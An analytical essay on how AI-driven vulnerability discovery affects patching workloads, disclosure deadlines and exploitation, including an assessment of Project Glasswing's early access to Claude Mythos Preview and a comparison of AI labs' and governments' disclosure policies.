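Large vendors have paid staff to fix vulnerabilities, but their customers are left to test and install the patches. Microsoft's monthly release covered 118 vulnerabilities in May 2026 and 622 in July. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, writing in WeLiveSecurity, fears that customers will either leave more software unpatched or install patches without testing them.

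The public databases are also under strain. CISA counted more than 67,000 new CVEs by September 2026. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity ratings and lists of affected products to CVE records. Greig reported that submissions to it grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that in early 2026 they were a third higher than a year earlier. NIST had already fallen far behind in 2024. When an entry is incomplete, the town hall's technician has a CVE number but may not know whether the flaw affects anything in the building.

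Some equipment may never get a patch. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial controllers, medical devices and household gadgets, which may have fixed maintenance windows or software that only the manufacturer can change. Routers are another example, and Greig notes that the router company Totolink is among the handful of vendors whose products account for many of this year's disclosures. If the maker no longer supports a device, the main benefit of disclosure is that its owner learns to replace or disconnect it. CISA issued a directive about unsupported devices at the edge of networks in early 2026, but its directives bind only federal civilian agencies. The objection to disclosure still applies to people who keep such a device because they don't read security notices or can't afford a new one.

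### Can AI lighten the load?

People usually answer the maintainers' complaint by saying that AI can also check reports and write patches. There is some evidence for this, since Chrome's developers deal with reports that credit an AI system in about half the time they need for other outside reports, perhaps because the AI-credited reports are more complete.

AI-generated patches are often unreliable. Bressers (2026) reports in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* that about half of the AI-generated patches in a study Hoodlet co-wrote did not work. Heldt and colleagues also found that AI systems often failed at repair and judged their own repairs poorly.

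AI-written patches can be worth trying even if half of them fail. If a maintainer needs eight hours to write a patch and one hour to check an AI's attempt, trying the AI first takes 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours on average. The project that could fix ten flaws a week can now fix 16. But it still receives 25 reports a week, so its backlog keeps growing. New reports start to miss the 90-day deadline in about the 23rd week instead of the ninth. The time saving disappears if bad patches get past the check and the maintainer has to release a second patch.

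Using several AI tools to check one another's findings may not help much. In a report from Contrast Security, tools that look for flaws in applications agreed on just 5% of their findings (Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*). Some of the rest are probably false alarms, but others may be real flaws that only one tool found, so a maintainer can't safely discard a finding because a second tool missed it. If many of these single-tool findings are real flaws, the case for hurrying is also weaker, because attackers with different tools would rediscover fewer of the flaws that defenders fix.

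Anscombe hopes the load is temporary. If AI works through the old software and developers check new code before release, discoveries would peak and then fall. He admits this may be misplaced optimism, and there is little sign so far that the flaws are running out.

### Do more disclosures cause more attacks?

Google's September 2026 study covers both disclosures and attacks over the same months. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that exploited vulnerabilities rose too. The n-days in the last row are the totals minus the zero-days.

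| Monthly average | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All exploited vulnerabilities | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |

The n-days nearly tripled, as one would expect if disclosures were helping attackers. Zero-days rose less, and much of that increase came in August, when Google counted 22.

In one case that closely fits the objection, an AI agent from the company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human help. Within four days of disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups had started within seven days. None is known to have had the flaw before disclosure. Still, remote-access software is an obvious target, so one of them might have found the flaw later anyway and used it quietly.

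A common reply is that attacks have not kept pace with disclosures. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of CVEs rose by 45%. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed had doubled in a year to 8,539 in the second quarter, while the number newly exploited held roughly steady at 40. Google's figures show the same pattern less clearly. The 127 exploited vulnerabilities it counted in 2025 equal about 0.26% of that year's CVEs, and the 141 it counted in the first eight months of 2026 equal about 0.21% of the CVEs that CISA had counted by September.

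Harm can increase even as the share of disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploit falls, because it depends on the number of attacks. If attackers exploited just 0.2% of any extra disclosures, another 50,000 disclosures would give them another 100 vulnerabilities to use.

We can't attribute the increase to disclosure without knowing what attackers would have done without it. They might have used other flaws, in which case the extra disclosures changed their methods more than the number of victims. They also have better AI than they had in 2025, so they could have exploited more n-days even if disclosures had stayed level. Rapid7's annual report found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed serious flaws had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146, before the steepest growth in disclosures.

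Attackers are sometimes active before a vulnerability is disclosed. GreyNoise's *The internet changes before the advisory drops* tracked 104 surges of suspicious traffic aimed at network equipment, and 68 preceded the disclosure of a vulnerability in the same vendor's products, with a median lead of 11 days. Some of those surges may have been unrelated to the vulnerabilities disclosed after them, but a rise in traffic around a disclosure still doesn't prove that the disclosure caused it.

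The most direct evidence comes from Garrity, who gathered 1,061 vulnerabilities found by AI and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Poireault (2026) observed in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that this tempers predictions of a "vulnpocalypse". With only 14 cases, though, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after a vulnerability is published.

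AI-found flaws may also be more dangerous than average. Google judged that 50% of the AI-found flaws it could identify would let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of other CVEs. It says much of this difference arises because researchers tend to point AI agents at important systems. High-risk disclosures of all kinds rose from 131 in January to 350 in August but remained about 3% of the total. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google attributed the rise to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors' release cycles, so comparing two months can mislead.

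Google says that public data undercounts AI-found vulnerabilities and that their confirmed exploitation is an early indicator rather than an established trend. That seems right. Disclosures have probably led to some extra attacks on people who patch late, but none of these counts can show how many, or how many attacks the patches prevented.

### The best deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2008 paper by Ashish Arora and colleagues, models a planner who sets the disclosure deadline in the public interest and a vendor who then decides when to release its patch. Working faster costs the vendor money, while much of the harm from attacks falls on its customers, so it tends to release the patch later than would be best for everyone. A deadline pushes the vendor to hurry, but if it is too short, attackers learn of the flaw while users have no patch. A deadline that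 is too long removes that pressure and leaves the flaw open to anyone who finds it independently.

A simplified model shows how AI might change the best disclosure deadline. Let *h* be the expected harm per day while a flaw is secret, and *H* the larger harm per day once it is public but unpatched. Assume that vendors who can finish a patch by the deadline release it that day, and that the others release theirs as soon as they can.

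Adding one day to the deadline increases harm by *h* for each vendor that was ready, because its users wait another day. It reduces harm by *H* − *h* for each vendor that wasn't ready, because the flaw stays secret a day longer. If a share *q* of vendors miss the deadline, the increase and the reduction balance when (1 − *q*) × *h* = *q* × (*H* − *h*), which simplifies to *q* = *h*/*H*.

If a public flaw is 20 times as dangerous per day as a secret one, the best deadline is one that 5% of vendors miss. By this measure, a deadline that every vendor meets is too long. The 2.3% miss rate for Project Zero's deadline in 2019 would have been about right if a public flaw was some 43 times as dangerous per day as a secret one.

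Faster exploitation can make the best disclosure deadline longer or shorter. If attackers get quicker at using published details, *H* rises and the deadline should be longer. If they rediscover more secret flaws for themselves, *h* rises and the deadline should be shorter. If *H* and *h* both double, the best deadline doesn't change, but users suffer twice the harm. Faster patching shortens the best deadline, because the same share of vendors can finish in fewer days. When everything speeds up at once, the best deadline probably gets shorter, mainly because of faster patching and more rediscovery.

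This gives a way to judge the new 30-day limits. At the 2026 pace of Chrome's developers, at least half of outside reports would still be unfixed after 30 days. That share would be right only if a secret flaw were at least half as dangerous per day as a public one, which is a strong assumption for most software. The limits have not taken effect yet, and they are meant to make vendors fix flaws faster. But a single limit for all vendors will be too long for a browser maker and too short for a volunteer developer.

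The calculation also leaves out harm that occurs after the vendor releases the patch. As attackers get faster at building exploits from patches, more of the harm occurs in the patch gap, between a patch's release and its installation. Changing the vendor's deadline does little to prevent that harm.

### Alternatives to disclosing everything quickly

One way to reduce that harm is to patch the most dangerous flaws first. Rapid7 argues that success "can't be about patching as much as possible" and should depend on finding the exposures that attackers can reach. CISA has adopted a version of this idea. Garrity describes a directive that gives agencies as little as three days to patch a flaw, depending on factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting it, whether they could automate the attack and whether the system is open to the internet.

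Since attackers use only about 1% of vulnerabilities, even a mediocre ranking saves a lot of work. Suppose attackers will use ten flaws out of 1,000, and a ranking puts eight of them in its top 100. A technician who installs those 100 patches immediately does a tenth of the work and removes most of the danger. However, the other two flaws are still open, and an attacker may need only one.

Rankings also depend on information that arrives late. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 vulnerabilities against its decoy machines, only 12 of which had reached CISA's catalogue. Of the 2025 vulnerabilities used in ransomware, 56% were first noticed in zero-day attacks. Xiao and colleagues warn that Microsoft's ratings of how likely a flaw is to be exploited are calibrated to human researchers, so they may need revision as capable models spread.

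Finders could also pace their reports to match what maintainers can fix. In the earlier example, a finder would send the project its ten most serious reports each week and count the disclosure deadline from the day it sent them. Fewer flaws would become public without a patch. But the finder would hold a growing list of unfixed flaws. The list would be valuable to a thief, and others might rediscover the flaws on it. Finders who work separately can also overwhelm a project even if each one paces its reports. Gold Eagle, a clearing house that the US government set up in July 2026 to coordinate the discovery and repair of vulnerabilities, could in principle help. Pacing makes most sense for hard-to-find flaws in projects with few maintainers, and least for easy-to-find flaws in popular software.

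A more lasting remedy is to remove whole classes of flaw. Many serious vulnerabilities come from mistakes in handling a computer's memory, and some programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most of these. Google reported in 2024 that such mistakes had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after it began writing much of its new code in safer languages. Flaws prevented this way need no report, patch or disclosure deadline. But rewriting old software takes years, and safer languages don't prevent errors in a program's logic, such as the one behind the criminals' zero-day in May.

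Organisations can also limit what an attacker can do after breaking in. The clinic could keep its scanner on a separate network that can't reach the patient records, and keep backups that an intruder can't delete. Of these measures, only this one protects a device that will never get a patch, and it works whether the attacker used a zero-day, an old flaw or a stolen password. It also helps when a patch comes too late. In September, attackers were exploiting two zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler equipment, and Charles Carmakal of Mandiant advised customers to look for intruders before installing the patches: "Patching alone may not eradicate the threat actor from your environment."

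Separating networks is more likely to slow an attacker than to stop one. GPT-6.2 Astra usually got through AISI's hardened network in less than a day, so the delay is most useful to an organisation that has someone monitoring its network. A large bank has staff doing this at night, but a clinic usually has to pay an outside company.

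## What happened when selected defenders got a strong model first?

Project Glasswing put the argument for early access into practice by letting about fifty organisations use Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, while most attackers had nothing as good. The organisations found thousands of vulnerabilities and published far more than usual. It is harder to tell whether anyone's computer became safer, because the public record covers what vendors disclosed but not which fixes users installed.

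### Who got access

Anthropic launched the programme with eleven partners: the software makers Microsoft, Google and Apple; Amazon's cloud business; the chip and network companies Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. All are based in the United States, and most make software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others, which it did not name. Participants could search their own software and open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in credits for these searches and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the launch, so its effects could have begun in March.

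In June the programme grew by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new members worked in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted that Anthropic declined to name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access. In October, Anthropic moved the existing members into the highest of three new access tiers.

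### Found, disclosed and patched

According to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May, and most had found hundreds each. The announcement gave no figure for how many they had fixed.

Anthropic has published more about open-source software, which it searched itself. These figures cover flaws of every severity:

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
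|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The May figures for reports and patches come from Coopersmith's mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model reports before anyone has checked it, so the first row is not a count of confirmed flaws. The totals also include findings from Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

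Most of the candidates that people have checked were real. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. That rate is generous, because it includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. The model's severity ratings have been less reliable. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that it rated serious and agreed with that rating for 1,094, or 62%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings in Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of them serious. Anthropic didn't explain who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws as serious. If those ratings came from the model and were equally inflated, the true number of serious flaws would be nearer 5,000 or 6,000.

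Patches have lagged well behind reports. Between the two dates in the table, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to patch the other 4,458, even if Anthropic sent no more. That estimate is probably too long, because many of the reports were recent, Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without an outside check are false alarms. Still, maintainers are short of people, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports to give them more time to write patches.

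### Firefox

Mozilla comes closest to showing what a well-staffed project can do. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced in April that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 148 had fixed 22 found by Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI counts Mozilla among the partners in Project Glasswing. Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026) says instead that Mozilla was not part of the project and got the model through its existing relationship with Anthropic.

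The jump from 22 to 271 reflects more than the difference between the two models, because Mozilla had also built its own search system in the meantime. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both the better models and the better system. It also breaks down the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, roughly a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the total.

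Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It doesn't build an exploit before giving a high rating, and an attacker usually needs several such flaws to take over the browser. Even so, Mozilla quickly fixed a large number of them, in a program that updates itself on users' computers. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A volunteer project with three maintainers could run the same search, but it couldn't write that many patches in a month.

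### Thirteen firms with access and 267 without

Totals like these don't show what would have happened without Mythos Preview. The economist Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London tried to estimate that in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, published in November 2026.

Mosk started with every CVE published since January 2024, added 720 vulnerabilities that appear only in a Chinese national database, and assigned each one to the firms whose products it affects. The early-access group consists of 13 firms: the eleven launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The comparison group consists of 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic had extended its ban on Chinese customers to all Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, so none of these firms could get the model at any point. Mosk compared the six months before the launch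 with the six months after.

This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the firms without access to estimate what the others would have done without it. Suppose monthly disclosures rose from 30 to 90 at firms with access and from 10 to 15 at firms without it. The first group's disclosures tripled, but they might have risen by half even without access, as the second group's did. Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives an estimate that access doubled disclosures.

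The study does this with a regression on *N*, the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a month:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *b* × access

The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more software than a router maker. The month effect accounts for changes that affected every firm. "Access" is 1 for a firm that has the model that month and 0 otherwise, so *b* is the effect of having it. Because of the logarithm, *b* measures proportional growth.

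The answer is right only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Project Glasswing, which nobody can observe. Mosk found no significant divergence between the groups before the partners got the model. When Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the estimated effect was close to zero. A crackdown on disclosure in China would also have distorted the comparison, but Chinese vendors published more of their own vulnerabilities after April.

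Mosk estimates *b* at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or roughly 36 more per firm each month, from an average of 29. The group has only 13 firms, so the margin of error is wide, and a cautious method puts the increase between 40% and 240%. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm also roughly doubled, so the model was not finding only easy or trivial flaws.

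The launch also seems to have changed where outside researchers, who did not have Mythos Preview, look for flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams active in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' software reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there than expected from a comparison with researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the software of other firms outside China, and were as likely as before to be active. Firms without access may therefore have gained some of the researchers that the model displaced. But the numbers are tiny. The typical researcher who had concentrated on the 13 firms reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the fall may also continue a decline that began in 2025.

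### How much was due to the model?

The estimate drops from 120% to about 40% when Mosk compares the 13 firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. These 26 are in some ways a better match than Chinese firms. The 27 best-known Chinese firms each disclosed about five vulnerabilities a month before the launch, compared with 29 for a firm with access, and China's reporting rules affect what they publish and when. Comparing the 13 firms with only those 27 gives an estimate of about 90%.

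The 40% estimate may be too low for two reasons. First, the comparison stops in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June, and the gap with the Chinese firms was mostly smaller in the first two months than later. Second, some of the 26 may have had the model from the start. Mosk counts Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, among the firms without access, but Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare had used the programme to find 2,000 flaws. Cloudflare has so few CVEs that this mistake hardly changes the result, but most of the other early users are unnamed, and more of them could be in the comparison group.

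The 120% figure may also be too high for Mythos Preview alone. The 13 firms could use Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, while Chinese firms could not. When Mosk estimated that model's effect separately, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. The split is rough because some partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, which the calculation counts as part of the Opus 4.6 period.

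The names of the finders raise a bigger doubt. In an average month, the firms' own teams went from about 4 credited finds per firm to 32, as one would expect if the model was responsible. But reports from outsiders went from 18 to 54, a larger absolute increase. Most of that increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024, so established researchers could still have moved elsewhere. A few of these newcomers may have worked for other partners, but most were probably using ordinary AI tools, which had become good enough to find real flaws, on famous products. In that case, part of the 120% would have happened without Project Glasswing.

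Epoch AI found that serious disclosures at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search for vulnerabilities had also risen sharply, through Anthropic's credits and a similar OpenAI effort called Daybreak, so Epoch's point that older models might have done as well with the same budget applies here too.

Mosk's comparison doesn't answer this objection, because the partners received the model and the credits together. If the money explains most of the results, a government could get much of the benefit by paying for searches with models that anyone can buy. There is some evidence that this would help. According to Anthropic, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. Separating the effect of the model from that of the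 money would require running an older and a newer model on the same software with the same budget.

### Repairs and attacks

Among the flaws that the 13 firms fixed, Mosk found no sign that the large number of discoveries had overwhelmed the people who write patches. Relative to other vendors, these firms took no longer than before to release patches for vulnerabilities reported through the Zero Day Initiative, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that package fixes for Linux users still took a median of one day. However, both measures leave out flaws still waiting for a fix, which a bottleneck would affect most.

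Relative to Chinese firms, the share of the 13 firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. This drop of about two thirds may overstate any fall in the danger, because a share can also fall when the total grows. Before the launch, the 13 firms had about 380 disclosures a month between them, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those within three months, or 1.7%. If disclosures double to 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 0.9% even though nobody has prevented an attack.

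This is roughly what happened. Exploited vulnerabilities stayed at about 6.5 a month, and the number of zero-days among them did not measurably change. Mosk therefore calls the fall in the share "suggestive" and does not claim that defenders found flaws before the attackers who would have used them. Before the launch, attackers had already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so such an effect would take time to appear. The numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in exploited vulnerabilities, though they do rule out a doubling.

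The unchanged count is still good news for those who feared that more disclosures would mean more attacks. Attackers seem to have largely ignored the extra vulnerabilities, at least for the first three months. But the number of vulnerabilities with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, so attackers will have more ready-made exploits if they return to these flaws later, as they often do. Their success will depend on how many users have installed the patches by then. Mosk has no data on installation, so the study counts all patches equally, regardless of how many users installed them.

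### The backlog

The 13 firms each disclosed an extra 36 flaws a month, or about 470 altogether, including minor ones. But the partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mosk infers that a shortage of people to fix flaws may be holding back disclosure, and that the model found more flaws than the 120% figure reflects.

The two numbers cover different groups, so the gap is smaller than it looks. If each of the fifty or so partners had found an equal share of the 10,000, the 13 firms would have had about 2,600. At 470 a month, they would need five and a half months to disclose them, if they found nothing new. The largest firms probably found more than an equal share, so disclosure would take longer. But 470 is a cautious estimate that gives a small firm's growth as much weight as Microsoft's. The 13 firms' actual total rose by about 1,100 a month, mostly because of Microsoft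 and Google.

CVE counts also miss many repairs. Mozilla put 316 of the flaws it fixed in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers. Cloudflare had found 400 serious flaws by May, but Mosk's data show only about one CVE a month for its products from June to September. Those flaws were in systems Cloudflare runs itself, so it can fix them without asking customers to install a patch. Many of the thousands of flaws missing from the partners' CVE counts may therefore have already been fixed or never have been serious.

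The backlog in open-source software is better documented. Thousands of reported flaws have no patch, and maintainers may not have heard about others. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them after that check. Anthropic says limited capacity is delaying its reports of confirmed flaws. Some of the other 4,147 may be among those it reported directly.

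Other people can find these flaws too. Garrity counted 18 that someone had already patched when Anthropic reported them. In those cases the other finder, or at least whoever fixed the flaw, was friendly. An attacker who found the same flaw would have kept it secret, and more attackers can look now that open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview. Partners and maintainers needed the head start to make repairs, but much of it went into compiling lists of flaws that nobody has finished working through.

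### Who was left out

The firms that got the model first were among the richest in the world, and most already had large security teams. Mosk argues that a restricted release works like an export control set by a private company, because firms in the chosen countries can fix vulnerabilities in their software sooner, while those in China and Russia have to manage with weaker models. The release also favored some firms over others within the United States, where a small software company had no more access than a Chinese one.

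Anthropic had a reasonable case for starting with large firms. A fix in Windows or Chrome protects users everywhere, including in China, and giving the model to fewer users, with strict security, makes it less likely that somebody steals access. But starting with large firms doesn't help people who depend on programs that none of the partners make or search for vulnerabilities. In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

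Anthropic has since taken several steps in that direction, including some announced in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). A new fund offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. It may help less than its size suggests, because credits pay for computing and maintainers are mainly short of time. Business customers can also have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their own code, and security companies can build it into their products. In both cases users receive a result, such as a suggested patch, but can't give the model their own instructions. A hospital, for example, can therefore benefit from the model without being trusted with direct access to it.

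The three tiers followed on 6 October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets them out:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Checking vulnerabilities, responding to break-ins |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure |

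A volunteer maintainer with a paid Claude subscription can now apply for the first tier by proving their identity and describing their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Each tier includes recent Mythos models. The complaint about American control still applies to the top tier, Specialized Access, because Anthropic reviews every application for it together with the US government.

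These steps came late for most small defenders. Open-source maintainers could request access through a separate programme from April, but others had to wait until August for a product that ran on a Mythos model and until October to apply for the model itself. By then, open-weight models were at or near the level of Mythos Preview. The small company that makes the document reader could apply in October for a newer model than most attackers had, but it had missed nearly all of the head start that began in April.

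## Who decides what is published, and when?

Whoever finds a vulnerability usually decides first what to publish. If an AI laboratory finds another flaw in the document reader, few laws outside China govern when it must tell the small company or the public. The laboratory follows its own policy, which it can change. Governments decide what to do with the vulnerabilities they hold, and since June 2026 the US government has also influenced when companies release models that find vulnerabilities.

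### What the laboratories promise

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the most detailed rules. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 days beyond the usual deadline. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more. If nobody answers within 15 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the time runs out. It also promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

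The policy gives Anthropic a lot of discretion by letting it depart from a deadline for any "compelling security-related reason". In June, VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day limit, and that the policy seemed to contradict itself. Two rules in the current version are still hard to reconcile. Anthropic aims to share details with defenders once a patch is out, but it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. Anthropic may mean that it will share a summary first and the rest later.

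OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadline. OpenAI reports flaws privately and usually publishes only if the vendor agrees. It makes exceptions, for instance when attackers are using the flaw, when the vendor is unlikely to act, or when the public interest requires publication. Vendors probably prefer this to a fixed deadline, but it removes most of the pressure that Schneier considered essential. If he is right, vendors should take longer to fix flaws reported by OpenAI than those reported by Google.

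Google's Project Zero is the strictest of the three. By its own count, it had extended its deadline for only 10 of 2,103 vulnerabilities by July 2025. The longest extension, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, brought the deadline to 216 days. The team also generally refuses to give affected organisations a private early copy of a report, because it has seen this lead to leaks and slower patches.

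| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 90 days; 30 or 45 from January 2027 | None | 90 days; 60 from February 2027; 30 from January 2028 |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | May publish without consent | 7 days |
| Early public notice | A hash | None promised | Vendor, product and dates |

Project Zero intends its early notices for companies like the scanner's maker, which can plan for an update once it sees that somebody has reported a flaw in the document reader. The trial also included Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, and Project Zero was still adding entries to *Reporting Transparency* in November 2026. Willis conceded that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose software nobody else builds on, since only the vendor can act on them. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*,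 had "mixed feelings" about the idea. Some entries name one component of an operating system, which is a narrower clue than a product name, and such clues are more useful now that a rumour may be enough to find a flaw.

A laboratory can also limit what its customers publish. Anthropic at first required Project Glasswing's partners to keep their findings inside the programme, but relaxed this rule in May, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* explains that partners may now share findings with other companies' security teams, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, provided they follow responsible-disclosure standards. The change came as Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected to the secrecy in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive. His objection was reasonable, because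 under the original terms a bank in the programme could not freely have warned another bank about a weakness they shared.

### Proving a find without revealing it

Anthropic's early notice is a hash, a string of characters computed from the unpublished details of a finding. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing even one comma produces a completely different one. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches the earlier one. The hash is 512 bits long, so finding a different text with the same hash would take about 2^512 attempts, which no computer could make.

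Nobody can reverse the hash function, but an attacker can try to guess the hidden text. If that text were just "the document reader has a flaw in its image code", the attacker could hash millions of similar sentences and look for a match. Finders can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it.

A match proves that the text existed when the hash was published. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, that an AI model found it, or that nobody had found it earlier. It also doesn't prove that the finder kept the flaw secret, since they could have sent the same text to an intelligence agency the next day.

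The ledger on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard takes its dates from the company's own records, and a date can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Outsiders can rely only on the day someone independent saw or archived the hash. A dishonest finder could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder because withdrawn entries stay visible.

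Each ledger entry at first shows only the hash and a date. It shows the flaw's severity once the maintainer has the report, and the project's name only when the disclosure period ends. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by then, so roughly 2,260 entries were for flaws it had not yet reported or had withdrawn.

Hashes help the public check up on a finder, but they don't help the clinic. Google's notices do the reverse. They tell the scanner's maker what to prepare for and offer no proof that there is anything behind them. The other common methods have their own costs:

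- Delay gives attackers nothing until the chosen date, but defenders get nothing either, and nobody can check what the finder knew in the meantime.
- Redaction removes the parts of an account that would help an attacker most. The clinic could learn that it should stop opening documents from strangers, for example. But what remains is a clue, and better models make clues more useful.
- Totals show governments how large the problem is without pointing at any product. Nobody can verify them or patch anything because of them.

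Totals are more credible when hashes accompany them, because a trusted reviewer could pick 100 entries from the ledger at random and ask to see the details in confidence. If 90 were real flaws, the share of real flaws in the whole ledger would probably be between 83% and 94%. Anthropic already pays outside firms to check findings, but a reviewer who chose the sample and reported to the public would be harder to doubt.

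### When the US government holds the vulnerability

Intelligence agencies and police forces also find and buy vulnerabilities. The United States decides which ones to keep secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw that isn't public submits it, with a recommendation, to a secretariat at the NSA. Officials from about ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, Defense, Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security, then have five working days to agree or object.

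The officials consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for espionage, police work or military operations. If they can't reach a consensus, they vote. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven working days. Otherwise, they reconsider the flaw after a year.

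This calculation depends heavily on how likely others are to find the flaw. Suppose an agency wants to keep a flaw secret for three years. At the RAND study's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that no outsider finds and discloses it in that time is 0.943³, or about 84%. If AI had raised the rate to 50% a year, the chance would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. The 50% rate is hypothetical, but if the real rate has risen far toward it, a yearly review is too slow and officials should keep fewer flaws secret than they did in 2017.

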